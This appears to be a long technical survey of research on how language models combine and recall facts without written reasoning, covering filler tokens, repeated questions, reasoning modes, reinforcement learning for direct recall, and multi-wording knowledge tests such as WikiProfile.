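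In Greenblatt's test on 907 mostly easy competition problems, the model scored 45.2% without filler and 51.1% with counting to 300 plus a sentence in the prompt announcing it. It scored 50.4% with the counting alone and 45.8% with the sentence alone. Describing the numbers as distractors made no difference, and rows of dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting. The model evidently benefits from the extra tokens themselves, whatever the prompt says about them. This is good evidence for one model on mathematics, and it makes the same explanation likely for chained facts.

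Earlier models benefited little from filler. Pfau and colleagues report that tests in 2023 found no benefit for Claude 2 or GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, but little or nothing on other tasks. In the GPT-4 tests, unlike Greenblatt's, the model had to write the filler itself.

In his 2025 study, the earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024. Its score on the competition problems rose from 19.2% to 21.9% when he repeated each problem five times. GPT-4o gained nothing from repeats or filler, while GPT-5.2 improved from 27.0% to 31.0% with repeats and to 29.1% with filler. Too much filler can reduce the gain. On generated arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.8% without filler, 42.5% with counting to 100 and 39.2% with counting to 1,000. A negative result from 2023 is therefore weak evidence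 about later models, and the best amount of filler may differ between models.

### Solved examples and repeated questions

Solved examples can change a score considerably even when the model already knows every fact. Greenblatt also built questions that ask for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death. These are easier than chained questions because the model can look up both facts at the same time and then add them.

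Opus 4.5 got 64.7% of these sums right with no examples and the question stated once. Stating the question five times raised this to 84.7%, and adding ten examples to the five repeats raised it only one more point, to 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with repeats alone than with repeats and examples. Greenblatt says he does not know why repeats can substitute for examples.

The result is odd because repeats and examples provide such different things. Repeats add no information about the form of the answer, but they let the model process each fact again, this time knowing that it will have to add them. Examples come before the question, so the model can't use their positions to work on it, but they can show that the answer is a bare number, that it follows immediately, and that getting it requires adding two facts. If the 64.7% had come only from badly formed replies, repeats should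 not have fixed the problem so well. It seems more likely that Opus 4.5 could have answered many of the missed questions but did not prepare the addition in time.

Older evidence suggests that examples can help without teaching the task. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in few-shot examples with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell in most of the models they tested (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*). The examples helped mainly by showing which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how the question and answer were laid out. These were classification and multiple-choice tasks, where a short list of labels reveals much of the task. Open questions about sums have no such list, so the finding may apply less to them.

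The number of examples in the prompt also affects how well they suppress written steps. Greenblatt normally used ten, but he always used twenty for Gemini models because this greatly reduced how often they wrote out their reasoning. Comparing Gemini with twenty examples to Claude with ten therefore mixes a difference between models with a difference in format, although Gemini would have given fewer usable answers with only ten.

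Exact marking hides part of what a model can do with sums because it counts a near miss the same as a random guess. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six facts, it came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although the median total was 288. Its answers tended to be too low, particularly for sums of three or four facts, and Greenblatt suggests it sometimes skips a number.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the marking of leaked reasoning

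Users can't switch off reasoning on Gemini 3 Pro. Greenblatt worked around this by sending his questions through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies, and prefilling the start of the reply. If a response included reasoning, he marked it wrong even when the answer was correct. He also limited replies to 20 tokens.

The score depends on how the tester marks replies that contain written reasoning. Suppose a model gives 100 replies, of which 20 contain reasoning, and 40 of the other 80 are correct. The score is 40% if the tester marks the 20 as wrong, and 50% (40 out of 80) if the tester leaves them out. A careless tester who accepts correct answers from the 20 might report nearly 60%.

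The share of questions the model could have answered without reasoning is between 40% and 60%, depending on how many of the 20 it would have got right. Leaving the 20 out gives 50%, but this assumes they were as easy as the rest. Models tend to start reasoning on harder questions, so the true share is probably below 50%. Marking the 20 wrong gives a safe lower limit of 40%, which suits a study meant to show that an ability exists.

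The rule is less safe for measuring the effect of filler. Suppose filler stops the model from reasoning in the other 20 replies too, and it gets half of those questions right. The score then rises from 40% to 50% without any change in what the model can work out internally. Something similar may have happened with Gemini. Greenblatt reports that on a harder set of questions it very often gave invalid replies without filler, and that in general its rate of reasoning varied a lot with the amount of filler and the number of repeats, so he left it out of his graph of how accuracy rises with filler. Some of Gemini's gain from 46% to 60% could therefore come from better compliance with the format. Opus 4's gain from 17% to 31% is more trustworthy because users can turn off its reasoning and prefill its replies.

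The arithmetic problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* show how far the additions can change a comparison between two models:

| Addition to the prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Problem stated ten times | 68.3% | 59.8% |
| Counting to 100 | 31.8% | 58.7% |

Gemini leads in two of the formats and is far behind in the third. The filler in that format, counting to 100, may have caused Gemini to reason more often, and Greenblatt's rule counts such replies as errors. This is more plausible than the filler making Gemini so much worse at arithmetic, since filler helped it with competition problems and chained facts. However, the published table does not give the share of replies with reasoning.

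Conversely, Gemini might have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text, which would make its answers look immediate. Greenblatt estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that something like this made him significantly overestimate Gemini's performance. He points out that the model did badly on tasks that are very hard without written steps, including the four-hop questions, and that a much higher token limit did not substantially change its scores.

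The four-hop results are the strongest evidence for this argument. With reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered more than 95% of these questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro could presumably do about as well. If a fifth of Gemini 3 Pro's replies had involved hidden reasoning, it should have scored close to 20%, but it scored near chance. This assumes that hidden reasoning would be at least as common on four-hop questions as on easier ones, and that it would have had enough room. The second assumption is less of a concern because scores did not change under the higher limit.

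### Two bets on Euler's age at death

In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. He turned the prediction into two questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events with play money. One, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, asked whether by 2026 a model could give the sum of the atomic number of uranium and Leonhard Euler's age at death. The other asked for the name of the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. The second question is harder because the model also has to use the sum to look up the element.

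The rules for the uranium question addressed many of the problems with prompt format. They prohibited written steps, including anything like "X + Y = answer", and few-shot examples of similar combinations of facts, but the model could restate the question in a sentence before answering. The answer had to be correct at temperature 0, a setting that makes the software always pick the most likely token rather than choosing partly by chance. Allowing the restatement may have made the test easier than it seemed, since repeating a question can itself raise accuracy.

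Early attempts were inconclusive. One bettor got the right answer from an earlier version of Gemini after telling it that it would be able to answer correctly. Gao replied with a similar question that it got badly wrong. He said he wanted to know whether models could combine simple facts in general, and was looking for accuracy close to 99%. A model that knew 99% of the facts and got 99% of the additions right should get about 98% of the combinations right. He would have accepted 96%, but 70% would have meant that something was wrong.

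By the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 answered the uranium question correctly in all 128 attempts at temperature 1, where token choice is more random. It did so without examples or repeats, so it met the rule on few-shot prompting. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 knew the facts involved but failed when they saw the question once without examples. Changing only the prompt format, by adding ten examples or five repeats of the question, made them right every time.

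It is less clear whether this met Gao's broader aim. On similar sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% at best and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%, below Gao's 96% but well above 70%. Greenblatt argued that some questions in such a set will happen to be harder than the original. After Greenblatt posted his results, Manifold's betting price implied a 90% chance of a yes answer.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got the element question wrong in all 128 attempts, so the positive result comes from Gemini 3 Pro. With twenty examples, Gemini answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. Greenblatt concedes that Gao probably did not mean the rules to allow examples, but says that without them it was hard to keep Gemini from reasoning. He later found a longer prefill that prevented reasoning on this question.

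With Greenblatt's prompt, Gemini consistently reasoned at temperature 0, which the rules required, so that setting gave no valid measurement. Greenblatt repeated the request at temperature 0.3 until he had eight replies without reasoning. All eight answers were correct.

This behaviour is strange if temperature only affects how the software picks tokens. A model that answers immediately in at least 80% of its replies at temperature 1 should normally do so at temperature 0 too, because it then always uses the most likely opening. Perhaps the 80% left out replies with reasoning, or the service treats temperature 0 differently in some other way. In either case, changing the temperature changed whether the model reasoned, even though the setting seems unrelated to reasoning.

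Greenblatt concludes that both questions should resolve to yes. The case is strong for the uranium question under its written rules, but the case for the element question depends on a model that had to be kept from reasoning by unusual means. On a set of similar element questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.0% with filler and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3% with repeats, so combining facts this way was still unreliable.

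### Models that still allow this kind of test

In his December 2025 mathematics tests, Greenblatt could prefill the replies of Anthropic's models. For models that did not accept a prefill, he put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message, which is weaker because the model still writes its whole reply.

Later Claude models offer less control, since Opus 4.6 accepts no prefill and developers apparently can't turn off thinking on Opus 5.5. A tester who wants immediate answers from such a model is in much the same position as Greenblatt was with Gemini 3 Pro, and has to rely on examples, a token limit and a rule for marking replies that contain reasoning. If the model then scores lower than Opus 4, the cause might be weaker latent reasoning or more rejected replies. To separate these causes, a study needs to publish the share of rejected replies for each model and format.

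Models with published weights have this problem less. Testers can run them on their own machines, where they control all the text the model continues and can always write the opening of its reply. They can also see every token it produces, which rules out reasoning that a provider generates but does not return.

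## Simple factual questions with reasoning switched on and off

Written steps have an obvious use in a chained question, which requires an intermediate result. A question such as "Who is the author of this book?" has no intermediate result to find. Apparently, a model that has learned the author's name should be able to give it immediately, and reasoning shouldn't help a model that hasn't. Testers rely on this assumption when they treat a score on immediate answers as a measure of what a model has learned.

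In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption and found that it does not hold. They used three models from 2025 whose reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, and therefore the same stored facts, so any difference in scores must come from how it gets from the question to the answer.

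### The questions

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. One, SimpleQA-Verified, is a cleaned-up selection from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of obscure facts such as the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. To make it, Haas, Yona and colleagues (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025) removed duplicates and corrected or dropped faulty reference answers. They also favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, to keep the test hard.

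EntityQuestions consists of questions generated from templates. Gekhman and colleagues used 250 questions from each of four templates, which ask who a person is married to, who wrote a work, which company makes a product and which music label represents an artist. These questions have clear answers that are hard to guess.

Selecting hard questions for SimpleQA-Verified may have slightly exaggerated the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash have no separate reasoning phase, so choosing questions they miss could lower scores with reasoning off more than scores with it on. Reasoning also helped on EntityQuestions, whose questions were not selected this way.

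### Pass@k

For each question, the researchers sampled up to 100 answers in each mode and had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade them. They then calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a larger k, the measure shows whether a model can produce the correct answer, even if it rarely does.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an unbiased estimator for a question with n sampled answers, of which c are correct:

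pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct answer. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

Suppose a model gives 10 answers and 2 are correct. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. For k = 3, there are 120 possible sets of three answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives about 0.49. This formula uses the measured 20% as if it were the model's true success rate, so its result is too low on average.

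Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is equivalent to having an oracle pick the best of k samples. A programmer can use tests to find working code, but someone asking a factual question usually has no such check. Pass@100 therefore indicates whether a model can produce the right answer within 100 samples, not how often it would be right in use. Varied guessing can also raise the score, since a model that is unsure of a year may hit the right one by naming many.

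### A weighted measure of the gain

To summarise the effect of reasoning in one number, which they call Ω, Gekhman and colleagues first calculate the gain in pass@k for every k from 1 to 100, as a percentage of pass@k with reasoning off. They then take a weighted average of these gains, in which each gain has weight k:

Ω = Σ k × (pass@k on − pass@k off) / pass@k off, divided by Σ k

The weights add up to 5,050, so ordinary accuracy (k = 1) makes up only 0.02% of the total weight, while values of k above 50 make up about 75%. Ω mostly reflects whether reasoning helps a model find more correct answers over many attempts, and a model could score well even if reasoning did little to improve its single answers.

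Ω is also more sensitive to gains from a low starting score because it measures relative gains. An increase from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% gain, but one from 50% to 60% counts as 20%. Gekhman and colleagues found that Ω was higher for less capable models and suggest that these models hold more knowledge they can't express. That may be true, but equal gains in percentage points across models would produce the same pattern.

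### Gains on simple and complex questions

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets. The gap often widened as k increased, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, the gap should narrow as k increases, because the model without reasoning would eventually produce the same answers. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets models recall facts that they practically could not recall otherwise.

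The result for Qwen3-32B calls for some caution because its sampling settings differed between the modes. The software picked only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability with reasoning off, and 95% with reasoning on. The lower cut-off excludes more rare answers, which matters most at large k. Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical settings in both modes, so sampling differences can't explain its gains. Leaked reasoning can't explain the finding either, since written steps in the "off" replies would make the gap smaller.

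The gains do not seem to come from the minority of questions that need several steps. In SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of the 1,000 questions are labeled simple, and the other 97 are labeled as needing reasoning or more than one step. Reasoning helped no more on those 97 than on the simple ones. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the interval for complex questions included zero.

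Gekhman and colleagues caution that the complex group is small, so its intervals are wide, and that a proper test would need simple and complex versions of the same question. The labels are also doubtful because they come from an automatic classifier. It labeled a question about which drummer opened a certain taco restaurant as requiring reasoning, but not one about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, although it did label that one as multi-step. The EntityQuestions results are better evidence, since all of those questions come from single-fact templates.

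Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar effect by a different method. They made reasoning models answer immediately by forcing them to start with an empty reasoning section. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 45.2% on TriviaQA without reasoning and 60.1% with it. On Natural Questions, whose questions come from Google searches, it scored 24.6% without reasoning and 30.7% with it. Across three models and both datasets, scores fell by an average of 6.9 percentage points without reasoning.

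The smallest of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, lost less than one point. It might benefit little from reasoning, or it might have reasoned in its reply instead, as its mathematics scores suggest. On competition problems, it scored 65.5% with the empty section and 64.9% with normal reasoning. A model that small can hardly solve most such problems immediately, so it probably wrote out the steps in its reply. If it did the same on trivia, its "no reasoning" score does not measure immediate answers.

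### Meaningless reasoning traces

To find out why reasoning helps with questions that have no steps, Gekhman and colleagues first tested whether the extra text helps regardless of its content. They used only Gemini 2.5 Flash for this and the following experiments. They replaced each reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the trace's length, and had the model answer again.

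Meaningless text raised single-sample accuracy from 0.206 with reasoning off to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. Ordinary reasoning gave 0.279 and 0.569 on nearly the same questions, so the meaningless text produced most of the single-sample gain. Real reasoning traces had a clearer advantage at larger k, which Ω weights more heavily.

The model might also do better in reasoning mode because its training favoured that mode. To check this, the researchers ran a version in which the trace contained "Let me think." only once. This version used the same mode and equally meaningless text, so only the length differed. The longer trace gave consistently better results, so length has an effect of its own.

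One example asks when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. With reasoning on, it gave the correct year, 2018, although in its trace it only restated the question and planned a search it could not carry out. It also answered 2018 with a meaningless trace of similar length, but not with a single "Let me think." This example alone is weak evidence, because the model could easily have guessed either of two neighbouring years.

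Extra text supplied by the tester, like filler after chained questions, lets the model do more work in parallel but does not let it carry out a longer sequence of steps. Gekhman and colleagues describe the extra text as a way around the depth limit of a single pass, which is not quite right for text the tester supplies.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of more text grew, with small fluctuations, until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, and then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

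Real reasoning also has diminishing returns. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models and found that more reasoning did not consistently improve factual accuracy for most of them. Both Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6% on SimpleQA when the reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues compared shorter with longer reasoning and note that some reasoning can still be better than none, so their results do not contradict those of Gekhman and colleagues.

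They also found that longer reasoning made some models decline fewer questions. Their prompt told most models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B gave 25% more wrong answers on SimpleQA, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. The same prompt made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 decline over 80% of questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. Accuracy alone can't distinguish better recall from more guessing, and one sentence in the prompt can greatly change how often a model guesses.

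### Recalled facts as cues

The text of the real traces also matters. These traces rarely contain step-by-step derivations, but they often mention facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that writing these facts down makes the answer easier to recall. They call this factual priming, after the psychological finding that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

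To test it, they extracted the facts from each trace and gave them to the model as context, with reasoning off. The test would be worthless if the list contained the answer, so they used other model calls to filter it in two stages:

- The first removed facts that only repeated information from the question.
- The second removed statements that presented a given name or value as the answer to the question. They ran this filter once with the correct answer and once with the answer the model had given, since the two could differ.

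The second filter left other mentions of the answer in place. For example, if a trace listed several possible authors, the right name could stay on the list as long as nothing identified it as the correct one. The model might then have picked the name from the list instead of recalling it, so the researchers also tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer.

As a control for length, they replaced the facts with a repeated sentence stating that the context contained no factual information. The real facts did considerably better than this control and recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning. With the stricter filter, the gain was smaller, but the facts still did considerably better than the control. That filter probably understates the effect, because it can remove the right candidate from a list and leave wrong ones.

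Another version left reasoning on but replaced the trace with the list of facts. This worked even better, and on EntityQuestions it matched ordinary reasoning with far less text.

The paper's example asks for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With reasoning off again, it also answered correctly when given that list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. When given the meaningless control text, it named the seventh king.

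This example also shows how hard it is to judge whether a question is simple. It asks for one fact, but most people would answer it by counting through the kings in order. Some of the gain on supposedly single-step questions may come from steps like these, though this is less likely for questions such as who wrote a given book.

### Invented facts in the trace

The cues a model generates for itself may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts extracted from all 100 traces per question. They called a trace clean if every fact was correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They excluded traces that contained no facts or any facts the checker could not confirm or refute.

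| Dataset | Correct answers after clean traces | Correct answers after hallucinated traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this difference could come from the questions, because an obscure subject makes both false facts and wrong answers more likely. The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces within each question that had at least ten of both. They plotted the success rate after hallucinated traces against the rate after clean ones, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. They read a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts make a wrong answer more likely.

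The slopes are weaker evidence than they seem. A success rate based on as few as ten traces is imprecise, and when that rate is on the horizontal axis, the imprecision flattens the fitted line even when there is no real difference. The average difference within questions would be easier to interpret. The checker may also have misclassified some traces, because it was instructed to call a fact incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, which could count obscure true facts as false. A manual check of 20 labelled facts found no errors, but the sample is small.

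The researchers also simulated keeping only the traces that contained facts, all of them correct. This raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. In practice, this would require checking the facts with a search engine, and a user who can do that could look up the answer instead. The result is more useful as a hint for training, where developers could reward traces with correct facts.

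### Wrong answers and missing knowledge

A model that gives a wrong immediate answer may still have the fact. The scores above can be used to estimate how often this happens with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On SimpleQA-Verified, 79.4% of its immediate answers were wrong, and reasoning raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, equal to about a tenth of the wrong answers. On EntityQuestions, the gain equaled about a fifth of the wrong immediate answers. A tester who assumed that every wrong immediate answer meant a missing fact would often be mistaken, though the model still answered most of these questions wrong in a single attempt with reasoning.

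A correct answer after reasoning is better evidence that the model had stored the fact. Zhao and colleagues use a theorem from information theory to show that a fixed model can't gain information about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, by computing for longer. If the model names the right date more often than guessing would allow, the information was already in its weights. This holds only for facts the model can't work out from others. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) offers some experimental support. In its experiments, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not stored.

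Repeated sampling can't establish that a model lacks a fact either. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, drew 1,000 immediate answers per question from three small open models. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. They then added the correct answer to the candidates and scored them all with a simple classifier trained to judge answers from the model's internal states. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never produced it. This makes it hard to conclude from wrong answers alone that a model doesn't know something, but it doesn't show that a better prompt would have produced the answer, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

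### Reinforcement learning for direct recall

Training is another way to find out whether a model had a fact it failed to state. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and the training makes rewarded ones more likely. Developers mostly use it to improve written reasoning, but Yang, Zang and colleagues (May 2026), a different group from the one behind SOCRATES, applied it to immediate answers in *Beyond Reasoning*.

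Three open models were told to answer "with a single entity, as concise as possible". Each model gave five answers to each training question, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each answer right or wrong. Training then raised the probability of answers that did better than the average of the five. The training sets had 10,000 questions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, 5,000 for PopQA (which includes many little-known subjects) and 2,000 for SimpleQA.

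Facts learned from the training questions could have inflated the test scores, so the researchers searched the two sets for similar questions and removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. This reduced the Natural Questions test from 3,610 to 3,300 questions. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
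|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The average relative gain was about 27%. On Natural Questions, the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as the untrained 72-billion-parameter version, which scored 34.6%. The exception was SimpleQA, where the models so rarely answered correctly that the training had few successes to reward.

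#### Better recall or better wording

Part of the improvement may be in how the models phrase their answers. Yang, Zang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. People accepted 56 and 64, while the judge accepted 45 and 59. The gain in this sample was 14 points according to the judge but only 8 according to people, because the trained models' answers were easier for the judge to recognise as correct. The samples are too small for a precise correction, but they suggest that the table overstates the gain in recall.

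This effect can be large. Ma and Hewitt also trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, but let it reason before answering. On TriviaQA, the share of answers that exactly matched a reference rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, while the share whose extracted answer contained the reference rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. More than half of the improvement in exact matches was therefore a change in wording.

Wording probably doesn't explain all the gains in immediate answers. When Yang, Zang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, which should teach the expected wording most directly, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by just 1 to 4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers also helped little there. On PopQA, however, fine-tuning produced at least about three quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning depends on the questions.

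#### Rare answers that became direct answers

To see where the gains came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers per question from each model before training. They then looked at Natural Questions test questions where the model's most likely answer had been wrong. The trained model gave the correct answer directly about 52% of the time if that answer had appeared 9 to 16 times among the samples, and about 84% of the time if it had appeared at least 65 times. Even when the correct answer had never appeared, the trained model got 6–13% of the questions right.

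A model that fails a question in all 128 attempts may still have a small chance of answering it correctly. If it gives the correct answer once in 200 attempts on average, there is about a 53% chance that all 128 samples will be wrong. Some of the apparent recoveries may also be answers that the judge had repeatedly rejected for their wording.

The most useful questions to train on were those the models rarely answered correctly. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone gave about 83% of the full gain. The same amount of data from questions the models answered correctly most of the time gave only 31%. During training, the models occasionally produced a correct answer to one of the hard questions, and the reward made that answer more common.

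The pass@k curves support the view that training mostly made existing knowledge easier to reach. After training, one or two samples often did as well as 16 or 32 had before. But the gap narrowed substantially by 256 samples, so the untrained models could produce many of the same answers given enough attempts. In the tests by Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, the advantage of reasoning often grew with the number of samples.

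It is unclear how well the trained skill carries over to other kinds of prompt. Yang, Zang and colleagues found that training on one dataset also improved scores on others, except where SimpleQA was involved. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same method as a baseline, but they trained on multi-hop questions and included retrieved facts in the prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions hardly changed, from 28.7% to 28.5%. Because both the prompts and the training questions were different, the result does not show which difference prevented the gain.

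## One fact asked in several forms

The previous section showed that a wrong answer to a single question does not prove that a model lacks the fact. Asking about the same fact in several forms gives a better idea of what the model has stored and how easily it can retrieve it.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests and paraphrases

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Fabio Petroni and colleagues tested language models by turning facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checking which word the model put there. A year later, in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues found that models filled more blanks correctly when the sentences were better worded. A score from one wording is therefore only a lower limit on what a model knows. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues reworded sentences without changing their meaning and found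 that models often gave a different answer.

These findings suggest two standards for deciding whether a model has a fact. The lenient standard requires success with at least one wording, and the strict standard requires success with all of them. As testers try more wordings, measured knowledge can only rise under the lenient standard and can only fall under the strict one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Nitay Calderon and four colleagues, uses the lenient standard to decide whether a model has stored a fact and the strict one to decide whether it can recall it.

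### Ten questions about one fact

Calderon and his team built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One example in the paper is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The table shows what the ten questions could look like for this fact.

| Form | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion in context | The start of an article about Oasis, ending with "They played their first gig at" | The Boardwalk |
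| Question in context | The same text, with the direct question in place of the unfinished sentence | The Boardwalk |
| Direct question | "What is the name of the club where Oasis played their first gig?" | The Boardwalk |
| Direct question, reworded | "Where did Oasis play their first show?" | The Boardwalk |
| Reversed question | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | Oasis |
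| Reversed question, reworded | "What big band did their first ever show at the Boardwalk?" | Oasis |
| Multiple choice (four questions) | Each of the four questions above, with four options | A letter |

The reworded direct question and the first reversed question come from the paper. The other wordings are illustrations modelled on the paper's questions about the Scottish band Love and Money.

The context is the Wikipedia text that comes before the answer. It recreates the conditions in which the fact probably appeared during training, without containing the answer. The researchers used two context tasks, one with a question and one without, because a chat model that is only completing the sentence might write "a small club in their home city", which is plausible but doesn't state the fact. The question specifies what kind of answer is needed.

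A direct question asks for the item that appears later in the Wikipedia text, and a reversed question asks for the one that appears earlier.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used Google Search to help filter out those with more than one possible answer. Reversed questions needed the most care. For example, several films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a question asking for one of them also had to name its director. The researchers dropped a fact if any question about it failed the filter.

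They also checked by hand 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. They found three errors in a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong. Bad questions therefore probably explain only a small part of the failures.

### From eight replies to a knowledge profile

The researchers tested 13 models with and without reasoning, and collected eight replies to each question at temperature 1. This came to about 4.5 million replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled each reply as correct, incorrect, partially correct (for example, right but too general) or other, which includes refusals. A question's grade uses only the first two labels:

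g(q) = correct replies / (correct replies + incorrect replies)

If a question gets three correct replies, one incorrect, two partial and two classed as "other", its grade is 3/4. A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5, which requires at least five correct replies when all eight are correct or incorrect.

The grade ignores refusals, so a model that answers correctly once and declines seven times gets a perfect grade. The researchers tried three ways of handling partial and other replies and got very similar results, but none of the three methods counted a refusal as an error. This should matter little here, since they report that such replies were rare.

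A fact counts as encoded, or stored in the weights, if the model passes at least one of the two context tasks without reasoning. It counts as known if the model passes all four open questions, which cover both wordings in both directions. Neither definition uses the multiple-choice questions. Combining the two definitions gives five profiles, shown here with the share of facts in each for three of the models. In the paper, "thinking" means reasoning before the answer, whether from a reasoning mode or from an instruction to think step by step.

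| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

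In the last profile, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts or guessed it, or the context tasks may have missed a stored fact. The researchers left out facts that a model knew without thinking but had not encoded, because they made up less than 0.5% of cases.

### Results for models from 2025

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, however, they fail to recall 26–34% of all the facts despite encoding them (the paper's introduction gives 25–33%). With reasoning, this falls to 11–12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the best models is now recall rather than storage.

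Guessing from the context could inflate the encoding figures, since an article about a Manchester band makes a Manchester club a more likely answer. But the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encodes only 14% of the facts, so a model that has stored little can't guess most answers this way. Larger models may guess better, but probably not well enough to explain an encoding figure of 95%.

The paper also argues that making a model larger improves storage but not necessarily recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fall from 85% of facts in the 1B model to 23% in the 27B model, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. But the larger models also encode many more facts that they could then fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall improves with size, from 6% in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B, 37% in the 12B and 47% in the 27B.

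#### Answer-only prompts

When models answered without reasoning, every prompt asked for only the answer. For open questions, the instruction was "Respond only with the answer to the question." The context tasks had a similar instruction, so the strict format alone can't explain why models did better with context. The study did not test whether the format lowers scores on open questions, but it may, because a model replying in its usual way could mention related facts before answering.

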